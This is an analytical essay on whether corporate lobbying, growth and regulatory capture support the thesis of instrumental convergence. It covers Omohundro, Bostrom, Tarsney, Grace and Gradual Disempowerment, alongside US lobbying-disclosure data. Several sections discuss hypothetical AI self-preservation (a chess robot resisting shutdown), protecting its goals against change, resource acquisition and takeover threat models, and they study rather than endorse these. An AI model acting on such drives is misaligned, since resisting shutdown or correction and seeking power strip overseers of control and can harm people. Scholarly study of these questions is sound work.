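# Corporate lobbying, growth and regulatory capture as evidence for instrumental convergence

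## What instrumental convergence claims and how organizations could test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. If a hospital charity's final goal is to treat poor patients, its fundraising is instrumental, because the charity would have no reason to raise money that didn't help patients. An oil company's final goal may instead be to make a profit for its shareholders, yet both organizations raise money, protect their legal existence and hire capable staff.

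The thesis comes from the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers use it to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody has built yet. Many organizations with different missions already exist, and many of them leave public records of the money, size and political influence they seek. The AI researcher Katja Grace has used corporations to question the case for AI catastrophe. How well these records can test the thesis depends on the version, because some published versions are much stronger than others.

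### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that because the robot can't play when it is off, it will rank shutdown near the bottom by its own measure and act to prevent it, even though its goal doesn't mention survival.

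Similarly, Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals take physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better results, so a rational system will try to get more of them. Even the chess robot could use money for books and tutors. A system could get resources from others through trade, manipulation, theft or murder. Omohundro thought the net effect would be bad unless something countered it, and he proposed building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people. Companies and charities already operate under such laws, so their records show only the resource-seeking that remains after courts and regulators have restrained it.

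Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. He argues that achieving several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file. Similarly, an organization such as a charity can build up a reserve fund even if nobody there has an urge to accumulate money.

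Bostrom names five such goals:

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can act on its goal later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is likelier to achieve its present goals if its future self still holds them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information improve decisions, although an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own.
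- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into valued outputs, once the agent has counted the cost of getting and learning the technology.
- Resource acquisition, since resources can serve almost any project.

In an organization, the counterparts of convergent instrumental goals might be a reserve fund, a mission clause in the founding charter, a research department, better equipment and a growing budget.

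Of the proposed instrumental goals, philosophers have attacked goal-content integrity most directly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. The failure would have to occur while the agent still held the goal, and by the time the change matters, it no longer does. If that is right, a charity can rewrite its mission without any error in means-end reasoning, and one that defends its mission needs some other motive.

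Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that matter for organizations. His strongest prediction, unlimited resource acquisition, concerns a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can expand very easily. Agents that cannot expand so easily, or that compete with others of similar power, may find that acquiring more is not worthwhile. Every company and agency is in that position. Bostrom also warned that even when we can expect an agent to seek resources, its methods are hard to predict.

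### Political influence as a form of power

Political influence is not on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, but the concept of power connects it to them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) suggests that many if not all of the proposed instrumental goals are ways of gaining or keeping power, which he understands as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes in the world. An agent must continue to exist to keep this ability, and money and information increase it. Tarsney quotes another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition.

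Government decisions determine much of what an organization can do. For example, a ministry can grant or refuse a permit, and a legislature can set the rate at which the state pays for medical care. An organization that can influence such decisions can achieve results that would otherwise be out of its reach, which is power in Tarsney's sense. This influence can also serve goals on Bostrom's list, since a subsidy is a resource and an organization's survival can depend on defeating a hostile bill.

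The derivation holds only if government matters to the organization's mission, the organization has a real chance of changing the government's decision, and the attempt is worth the resources it takes. A village chess club, for example, would gain almost nothing from influence in parliament because no ministry regulates its games.

Three terms recur in the evidence on political influence. Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence policy, though in US federal data the term covers only what the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists and their employers to report. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. An organization can lobby for decades without achieving it. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms or lobbyists that deal with government, and it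 is one way capture might come about.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney pictures friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they named. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Once people want different things and will not defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous. A lobbyist pointing out a drafting error that nobody wanted is close to the pizza case. Regulatory capture is rivalrous by definition, because the public loses what the industry gains.

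### Three readings of one sentence

In Bostrom's formulation, a claim about what is useful implies a claim about what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims and adds a third, stronger one.

Goal Realization is the claim that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if the agents succeeded.

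Goal Realization is the easiest claim to defend, since one only has to show how money or power helps with many different projects. Goal Pursuit is about what whole agents do, and an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Ordinary costs can also keep an agent from pursuing something useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway.

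Thorstad mentions a further difficulty but does not develop it. Many arguments that agents will pursue something because it is useful assume that the agents have goals and optimize for them. This assumption is at least as doubtful for organizations as for machines. A university or ministry is a collection of departments, budgets and careers, and its stated mission may determine little of what it does.

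Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also concerns how far agents would go in seeking power. Most people want a salary, but far fewer seek great power at serious expense to others, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. Thorstad attributes this last fact partly to poor prospects of success and partly to most people finding world domination unappealing. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may put at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other states. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fall short and that a claim this strong needs a correspondingly strong argument, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

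### What one can predict without knowing the goal

Gallow and Tarsney both ask how much an observer could predict about a rational agent while knowing nothing about its final goals. They model this ignorance by treating the goals as randomly drawn.

Gallow considers a superintelligence that he calls Sia. His test of convergence is deliberately weak. An act passes if Sia's chance of choosing it from $n$ available acts is greater than $1/n$. With four acts available, one with a 30 per cent chance would pass, although Sia would probably choose another. He finds that Sia is biased in this sense towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving her own desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

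These biases don't guarantee any particular choice, because for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery. The bias towards having more choices later is the closest to seeking political influence, but Gallow distinguishes it from a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. He also points out that having more options has drawbacks, such as the effort of deliberation and the resentment of others. A company might face that resentment if the public learned how much access it had to officials.

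It is unclear how far these results apply to organizations. Gallow draws the value of each possible state of the world separately, so you can't infer how much Sia likes one state from how much she likes a similar one. With real goals, similar outcomes have similar value. A charity that values curing a patient in one town will also value curing a patient in the next, and more money keeps being useful for goals that extend across many similar cases.

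Tarsney uses a different method and reaches a more favourable verdict. He models choice as a decision tree, in which each choice leads to a new position with its own further options. Each position has a set of lotteries the agent could bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to every final outcome. If position $t_i$ offers every lottery that $t_j$ offers and some others, so that $\mathcal{L}(t_j) \subset \mathcal{L}(t_i)$, then $t_i$ confers more power. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose $t_i$ than $t_j$. If $t_i$ expands the set in every direction, such an agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to this, since they help with nearly any project.

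Real choices seldom nest so neatly, because most options close off something that another would have left open. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to one half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the rest.

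| | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minds only one outcome and likes the other three equally: chance of a good result | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that cares for only one outcome: chance of getting it | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would accept most outcomes chooses the power to block the few it dislikes, while one that would accept only a few chooses the power to bring one of them about. Organizations' missions differ in the same way. A trust that protects one forest mostly needs a veto over the road through it, while a charity seeking a particular cure needs someone to fund it. Both want influence, but counting their lobbyists would not show which kind.

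In Tarsney's analysis, the thesis predicts most for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because such power is useful for almost any goal. It may predict rather little in a world like the present human one, where organizations operate, because even the strongest cannot hope for absolute power there, and seeking power carries risks and closes off other options. If organizations turned out not to converge, Tarsney's point about near-absolute power would therefore still stand. Convergence among them would support the thesis in conditions that do not favour it, provided that they converge for the reason the thesis gives.

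### Breadth, reason and degree

Evidence from organizations therefore has to meet three tests. One is breadth, which is whether organizations with different missions behave in the same way. If only profit-seeking firms lobbied, their lobbying would tell us little about agents in general. Finding a few charities and universities on a register of lobbyists is not enough either, because the register omits organizations that don't lobby, and Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents are *likely* to do. The useful figure is the share that lobbies among organizations whose work depends on government to a similar extent. A chess club that doesn't lobby should not count against the thesis, because its work depends little on government.

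One part of the test is whether organizations lobby, grow or capture regulators because doing so serves their mission. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means and ends, but the same behaviour can also come from selection, in which organizations with some traits survive and others disappear, whether or not anyone chose those traits. Signs that lobbying serves the mission would include that it starts when a relevant bill appears, concerns matters the mission depends on, and stops when the matter is closed. The test is harder to apply to investor-owned companies because profit can be their final goal, so a company that lobbies for a subsidy is pursuing what it values almost directly. A charity that lobbies for the same subsidy is a more informative case, because it has to turn the money into something else to achieve its goal.

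Degree is how far organizations go, including what share of their budget they spend on influence, whether they stop once they have what they need, and what harm to others they accept on the way. Restraint is harder to interpret than excess. An organization may hold back because its people have scruples, as in Thorstad's bank example, because the law would punish it, as Omohundro hoped, or because rivals of similar strength make further effort not worthwhile, as Bostrom allowed. Only scruples would be evidence against the stronger readings, since an organization held back by the law or its rivals might go further if those constraints disappeared.

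### A hospital charity and an oil company

Suppose a hospital charity spends \$100 million a year on patients who cannot pay. The legislature is considering a cut in what the state reimburses for such care, which would cost the charity \$4 million. Its directors hire a lobbyist for \$100,000, because they believe she will lower the chance of the cut by five percentage points, an expected saving of \$200,000. Meanwhile an oil company faces a bill that would close a field worth \$80 million in profit. Its directors pay a lobbyist \$1 million for the same five points, which they value at \$4 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

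The example bears most directly on Goal Pursuit. Two organizations with different final goals have adopted the same instrumental goal, and in each case the directors calculated that it would serve the mission, which is the kind of reason Goal Pursuit requires. Since the example uses two organizations picked because they lobby, it can't show how many others do. If the charity's chief executive had hired the lobbyist with no bill pending, because the hospital across town had one, the example would no longer support Goal Pursuit, though the public filing could look much the same.

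The hiring shows only what the directors believed. Goal Realization needs evidence that the lobbyists changed the odds, and a bill's defeat is poor evidence of that, because the bill may have been likely to fail anyway. If the charity's directors had refused on principle to lobby and lost the money, that would count against Goal Pursuit but not against Goal Realization.

The charity's lobbying falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since it spent a thousandth of its budget to keep a payment it already had. The oil company could go further, for example by hiring officials away from its regulator until the agency's rules came to suit the company. That would be regulatory capture and would score higher on degree, but it would still be very far from disempowering humanity. Low spending doesn't prove that an organization has small ambitions, however. Suppose the charity also treats lung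 disease near the company's refinery, and its lobbyist asks for stricter air rules while the company's lobbyist asks for looser ones. Each then limits what the other can get, and both may spend little because an extra dollar would gain them so little against an opponent.

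## Arguments that the corporate record supports or undermines the thesis

Some writers treat corporations as a reason to doubt that powerful goal-seeking systems end in catastrophe, because people have lived with large companies for a long time. Others treat them as an early stage of the catastrophe. Both groups tend to conflate whether organizations seek power with whether seeking it ends in disaster. An organization can seek power for decades and do little damage, either because it seeks only a modest amount or because others stop it. It can also cause a disaster, such as a chemical spill, without seeking power.

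Instrumental convergence is mainly about whether organizations seek power. Even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of Thorstad's three readings of the thesis, is about how much power agents would pursue. Disaster would follow only if they also succeeded.

### Grace's substitution

The most direct argument against alarm is that of Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. She reconstructs the standard argument about AI in three premises:

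1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed systems are economically useful.
2. The outcomes that such a system wants will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they would either destroy humanity quickly or gather power until they controlled the future.

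The second premise relies on instrumental convergence. If most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, even a harmless-sounding goal puts it in conflict with people. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the two become rivals.

Grace then repeats the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Goal-directed behaviour is valuable in corporations too. Nobody knows how to write human welfare into a company's objective, and a company that only maximizes revenue might do well for a time and then use the influence it gained to harm society. Since corporations have more resources than individuals, they can be expected to eventually control the future. A few details don't carry over, such as the claim that machine-learning training can produce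 goal-directed systems by accident, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them. It concludes that corporations will probably bring about an existential catastrophe. Few people believe that, so she infers that the argument proves too much.

Grace says plainly that corporations seek power and that this causes problems, which people and other organized groups have kept under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Her objection is therefore to the claim that such power-seeking leads to disaster.

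Grace's argument reaches a false conclusion about corporations, so at least one of its steps fails for them, but this doesn't identify which one. The corporate record would undermine the instrumental convergence thesis if the failing step were the claim that most goals give a reason to seek power. Grace's concession suggests that the failure lies elsewhere, but it is weak support for the thesis. She offers it as common knowledge, without data, and it covers only corporations, most of which share the final goal of profit.

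### How well the premises fit a corporation

Grace also gives reasons to doubt each premise about AI, and several of them apply to companies. For example, "goal-directed" can describe anything from a thermostat to a utility maximizer, which always picks whatever scores highest on a fixed scale and so has a reason to control anything that affects the score. Grace imagines AI systems in between, which behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They plan and forecast, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains. Real companies seem to be like this. If so, they satisfy the first premise only in a looser sense than the second premise needs.

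Incentives can also restrain agents with bad goals. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Similarly, a food company whose owners care only about profit may still sell safe food, because if it didn't, customers would leave and inspectors would fine it. She expects such incentives to work on a narrower range of goals for more capable agents.

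Her most useful point for instrumental convergence concerns cost. Control of the universe would help her find romance, she says, but it is so expensive and difficult that she never considers it. A little arithmetic shows how an agent can want power and still not try to take over. Suppose a company is worth $V$ if it carries on as usual and nothing if it attempts a takeover and fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and is then worth $W$, it pays only when

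$$pW > V.$$

With $V$ at \$10 billion and $p$ at one in a thousand (both invented), success would have to be worth more than \$10 trillion. Lobbying passes a similar test easily, because it costs little and a company whose lobbying fails is nearly as well off as before. Companies could therefore converge on seeking some influence without converging on seeking control. An AI system might have a far higher $p$, and Grace accepts that takeover would probably be easier for it than for her. She asks whether it would be so much easier that takeover becomes the best plan for most goals, an empirical question that the standard argument leaves open.

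### Governments as the stronger organizations

One reply to Grace is that she picked the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the largest risks should come from the most powerful agents. Governments built nuclear arsenals and came close to using them in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Some have seized great power over their own people and killed millions. This record is much worse than that of companies, but it still falls short of permanent disempowerment, because no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever.

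The reply also weakens the case that corporate behaviour shows restraint. No major government would let an oil company keep nuclear weapons, and the state would probably break up a company that began to rival it. Companies may look modest because a stronger organization constrains them, and an AI system that outmatched governments would have nothing comparable above it. Grace could answer that governments have checked one another too, as when an alliance of states defeated Nazi Germany. That example fits her description of control by other organized groups, but it took an enormously destructive war.

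Governments also offer some evidence on whether organizations with different final goals seek the same things. Democracies, one-party states and a hereditary dictatorship have all built nuclear weapons. However, only nine of nearly two hundred states have them today, and rivalry explains much of the pattern, since the Soviet Union followed the United States and Pakistan followed India. Bostrom allowed that rivals might discourage further acquisition, but in these cases a rival made acquisition seem more urgent.

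### Writing the limits into the argument about AI

Defenders of the AI argument also reply that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Any one company contains a small fraction of the world's people, and its employees only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. AI developers, by contrast, can keep building more capable systems.

These defenders also drop the idea of a utility maximizer. They call a system goal-directed if it brings about some objective fairly reliably, and they think the danger comes from how hard the objective is. A system that does something all of humanity currently can't do must find a method that nobody has found, and many such methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. As people ask for harder things, they will build systems that can find such methods. A company looking for a cancer cure also searches for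 new methods, but it has to carry them out through staff who can refuse.

Grace anticipated replies of this kind. She says that if corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough, the argument about AI has to mention these limits so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Each limit added gives the argument's defenders something more to prove.

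If the limit is intelligence, "superhuman" is too low a bar. Grace uses it for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and large companies already meet that standard on many tasks. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* accepts that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and companies come closest to the collective kind, although he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group. The argument therefore has to concern AI systems that outperform organizations as well as individuals. Grace illustrates the gap between individuals and organizations with the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

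If companies are safe because they consist of people, the argument depends on AI systems being able to act without people who might refuse, leak or resign. That is plausible for systems that do their own work. But Grace points out that their power would also depend on what society allows them, such as wages, property and legal rights, which people might not grant.

Companies' limited coherence is the hardest limit for defenders to build into their argument. They would have to show that AI systems will pursue their goals more consistently than companies do, and Grace thinks economic pressure pushes both toward and away from such consistency. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal very thoroughly is less useful to its owner than one that stays within its role. Defenders who base their case on the difficulty of an AI's objectives do not have to show that AI systems will be more consistent,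 because on their account even an incoherent system is dangerous once it can do hard enough things.

Tarsney's point about near-absolute power gives defenders of the thesis a principled reason to include scale in the argument, because no company has a good chance of gaining such power. But they must then show separately that some AI system will have a good chance of gaining it. AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, still counts the objection as open. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes among its counterarguments that we need an explanation of why human groups such as corporations are not an existential risk. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

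### The claim that corporate power keeps growing

Other writers accept the comparison and conclude that corporations themselves are dangerous. In one version of the argument, corporations become more powerful as they grow, which lets them capture more regulation. Their externalities, the effects of their business on people outside it, also grow until the harm becomes a global catastrophe.

The usual evidence for growth is that the combined revenue of the largest American companies has risen relative to US gross domestic product (GDP). Combined revenue is a poor measure of growth because it can count the same goods more than once. Suppose a company makes and fits windows and earns \$100 million from householders. If it splits into a manufacturer and a fitter, and the manufacturer sells the windows to the fitter for \$60 million, the two companies have a combined revenue of \$160 million without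 making any more windows. Sales by foreign subsidiaries also raise a company's revenue without adding to US GDP.

The inference from size to power is similarly weak when it relies on equating a company's revenue with a state's tax receipts. A supermarket chain may take in as much money as a medium-sized state, but it can't tax, conscript or imprison anyone, and it must spend most of that money buying the goods it sells.

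Proponents cite rising lobbying budgets and falling corporate tax rates as evidence of regulatory capture. Lobbying budgets measure effort rather than results, and tax rates could fall because governments are competing for investment. Neither trend shows that companies have steered regulation away from the public interest.

The claim about harm depends heavily on the claim about capture. Two factories pollute no more under one owner than under two, so harm might grow only as fast as the economy. Size makes things worse if the larger company can block rules that would have bound the smaller ones. Power-seeking matters only at this step. A company that damages the climate by selling fuel causes harm as a by-product, which is not evidence for or against instrumental convergence. If it lobbies to keep selling the fuel, it is seeking influence, and if the lobbying succeeds, that pursuit of influence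 contributes to the harm.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Some writers are reassured by what companies have to do to make money. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short essay, calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good because they compete by providing products and services. That good depends on companies needing customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such needs have kept economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests, and that AI could remove those needs.

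Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions aligned with what they want. The explicit way is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The implicit way works because institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

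The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens of such states take less part in politics, while rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might develop similarly. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* had earlier described an economy of automated corporations, which it compared to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, conquer territory and mine more resources.

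The historical claim is only partly convincing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of people they treated with great cruelty, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment. It is not always necessary for good treatment either, since a hospital charity treats patients who can give it nothing. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the charity still needs donors, who have money to give.

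Kulveit and colleagues argue that disaster doesn't require any organization to seek power, or AI systems to scheme or grab it. Companies would adopt AI because it was cheaper and better, and those that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to competitors. Power-seeking does play a part in their account when companies use their wealth to influence policy and so become wealthier. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes.

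The tobacco case also illustrates an objection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the feedback in the scenario only ever reinforces the risk, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The tobacco industry did meet opposition. Governments restricted its advertising and banned smoking in many public places, and in 1998 most US states won a large settlement from the main companies. Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks between institutions and argue that they can backfire. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

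The campaign against tobacco also relied on voters, courts and lost customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that sort of leverage. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Jedlička stresses that people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Opposition to AI could begin while companies and states still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. But he thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

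## What lobbying disclosures record about who lobbies

Grace presented corporate power-seeking as common knowledge. In the United States, some of it is also on the public record, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the federal government to report who did the lobbying, on which subjects and how much it cost. Congress tightened the Act in 2007. In their review *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, the economists Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) explain that most research on lobbying concerns the US because other countries publish less.

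### What the Act requires

If an organization has no lobbyists of its own, the outside lobbying firm it hires does the reporting. The firm registers each client separately and reports every quarter how much the client paid. An organization that employs lobbyists registers in its own name and reports its expenses. Many organizations employ lobbyists and also hire firms, so one company's lobbying can appear in its own report and in the reports of several firms. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 has separate lines for income and expenses, with an instruction to complete one or the other.

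The Act exempts small amounts of lobbying. Under the thresholds in effect since January 2025, a lobbying firm need not register a client that pays it \$3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends \$16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. A person counts as a client's lobbyist only if she contacts officials more than once for that client and spends at least a fifth of her time for the client on lobbying.

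For example, Nvidia (2026), which designs chips for AI, reported \$1.29 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter. It chose five subject codes from a standard list of 79 (as of 2019): trade, energy, the computer industry, defense, and labor and antitrust. Under trade, it named three bills on export controls, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, and seven institutions it had lobbied, including the House of Representatives and the Treasury. It also named its five lobbyists, four of whom had held federal posts. It did not have to divide the \$1.29 million among the subjects or state what it wanted from anyone.

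For four of the five subjects, Nvidia wrote that no specific legislation was pending. A chip company still has reasons to lobby in such cases, because agencies also make decisions that matter to it, and a bill is often easier to influence before anyone has drafted it.

The Act leaves out many ways of seeking influence. It does not cover lobbying of state governments, which have their own registers and rules. A former senator who advises a company on whom to approach, but does little lobbying himself, can stay below the one-fifth limit and never register. Advertisements that urge voters to call their representatives don't count as lobbying, and neither do written comments on an agency's proposed rule. The exemption for comments matters for regulatory capture because a company can try to change a regulation through comments alone without reporting any spending.

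The number of registered lobbyists fell from 14,825 in 2007 to 11,654 in 2018, according to figures in Bombardini and Trebbi. Some may have left the trade, while others may have cut their reportable work to escape tighter rules. The register doesn't show how many did each.

The Act also does not cover donations to political groups. Some nonprofits may spend money on elections without naming their donors, as long as this is not most of what they do. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over \$180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Only some of those groups have to name their donors.

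The European Union's Transparency Register has weaker legal force than American disclosure law but covers more kinds of activity, including indirect work such as publishing position papers and organizing campaigns. Registration is a condition of certain kinds of access, such as meeting a European commissioner, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register. Companies estimate their yearly lobbying costs within broad bands, while groups that don't represent commercial interests publish their total budget and main sources of funding. A researcher can therefore learn more about who pays for a European campaign group than for an American one, but can't easily compare the European group's lobbying costs with a company's.

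### How few firms lobby

Organizations spent about \$1.5 billion on federal lobbying in 1998 and between \$3 billion and \$3.5 billion a year in the decade to 2018, according to OpenSecrets (formerly the Center for Responsive Politics). The total reached about \$4.4 billion in 2024, roughly three times the 1998 figure. US GDP also roughly tripled, so reported lobbying has stayed near 0.015 per cent of GDP. The rise in lobbying budgets is therefore weak evidence that corporate power keeps growing.

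Most publicly traded US firms don't lobby. In 2017, 766 of 7,646 did, or about a tenth. Bombardini and Trebbi take this count from the economists Huneeus and Kim, and it agrees with an earlier review by de Figueiredo and Richter, as summarized in Oxfam America's *Why does the lobbyist cross the road?* The share among all businesses must be far smaller, since most of the millions of US businesses are tiny.

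Firms that lobby have nearly four times the sales of those that don't. Among firms that lobby, one with 10 per cent more sales spends about 10 per cent more on lobbying. A firm that sought to accumulate influence without limit might be expected to spend a growing share of its income on lobbying as it became richer, but in this data larger firms that lobby spend about the same share of their sales on it as smaller ones.

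A firm that doesn't appear in the register may still pay for lobbying through a trade association. The US Chamber of Commerce spent the most in 2018, almost \$94 million, and associations of estate agents and drug manufacturers were also near the top. An earlier study by Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries rely more on associations when they have many competitors selling similar products. That makes sense, because a tariff on imported steel helps every domestic steelmaker, so a small one has little reason to lobby for it on its own. Associations account for less than a quarter of business lobbying by Huneeus and Kim's count, but they may represent many firms. The figure of one tenth therefore understates how many firms seek influence, though it is unclear by how much.

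### Why the same firms lobby every year

Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed publicly traded firms from 1998 to 2006 and found that 92 per cent of those that lobbied in one year also lobbied in the next. If 100 of every 1,000 firms lobby, about 8 of them stop each year. For the share that lobbies to stay at a tenth, about 8 of the other 900 must start, so a firm that doesn't lobby has less than a 1 per cent chance of starting in a given year.

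They infer that entering politics has an up-front cost. A new entrant has to find good lobbyists, learn how Congress handles its issue and get to know the relevant officials. Suppose lobbying brings a firm a gain of $v$ a year and costs $c$ a year, and that starting costs a further $F$ once. If the firm plans over $T$ years and we ignore interest, it should start only when

$$T(v - c) > F,$$

but a firm that has already paid $F$ should continue whenever $v > c$. Let $c$ be \$200,000, $F$ be \$500,000 and $T$ be five years (all invented). A firm then needs a gain of more than \$300,000 a year to start but only \$200,000 to continue. One that gains \$250,000 will lobby this year if it lobbied last year, and otherwise won't.

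Persistence in lobbying doesn't by itself prove that starting to lobby is costly. A defense contractor sells to the government every year, so it has a reason to lobby every year even if starting is free. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra therefore also studied how firms responded in 2004, when the yearly cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers fell sharply because temporary legislation expired. The firms that began to lobby on immigration were mainly ones that already lobbied on something else. Among these, the response depended on how much the issue mattered to the firm's business, not on how much it had lobbied before.

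This is some of the better evidence that firms lobby for the reason proposed in the instrumental convergence thesis. Some firms responded when a relevant law changed, and those with more at stake responded more. But the entry cost kept many others out, including some that presumably needed the visas, much as the time it would take deters Gallow from trying to become a billionaire. The findings support a conditional version of Goal Pursuit, in which firms pursue influence if they are large enough to recoup the entry cost.

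Persistence also makes a firm's motive harder to establish. Lobbyists hired to fight one bill may look for other bills to work on, partly to keep their jobs. The firm would then remain on the register long after its original reason for lobbying had gone.

### Registrants that don't seek profit

Most of these firms share the final goal of profit, so the test of whether organizations with different goals also lobby depends on the other registrants. Business accounts for around 80 per cent of lobbying spending, according to Oxfam America. The rest comes from organizations with very different missions. Unions lobby on wages and working conditions, universities on research funding, and AARP, which represents older Americans, on pensions and health insurance. The Open Society Policy Center, the advocacy arm of George Soros's foundations, was among the largest spenders of any kind in 2018. Coefficient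 Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has hired the lobbying firm Kyle House Group, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying reports. The funder's stated aims include addressing the safety of advanced AI.

Cities lobby too, and the reporting form has a box for clients that are state or local governments. But the Act exempts public employees acting in their official role, so a city that hires an outside firm appears in the register, while one that sends its own mayor and staff to Washington usually doesn't.

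Some of these missions are less distinct from profit than they look. AARP receives royalties from insurers that use its name, so its position on health insurance can affect its income as well as its members. In other cases the reasoning from mission to lobbying is clearer. Oxfam America's article is by a former registered lobbyist who worked on poverty. After reading how large the returns on lobbying might be, he argued that charities should stop treating it as "a part-time hobby" and that they owed it to their public mission to fight as hard as their opponents. He recommends influence as a means to a charitable end, as Goal Pursuit predicts, but he also complains that most charities don't pursue it.

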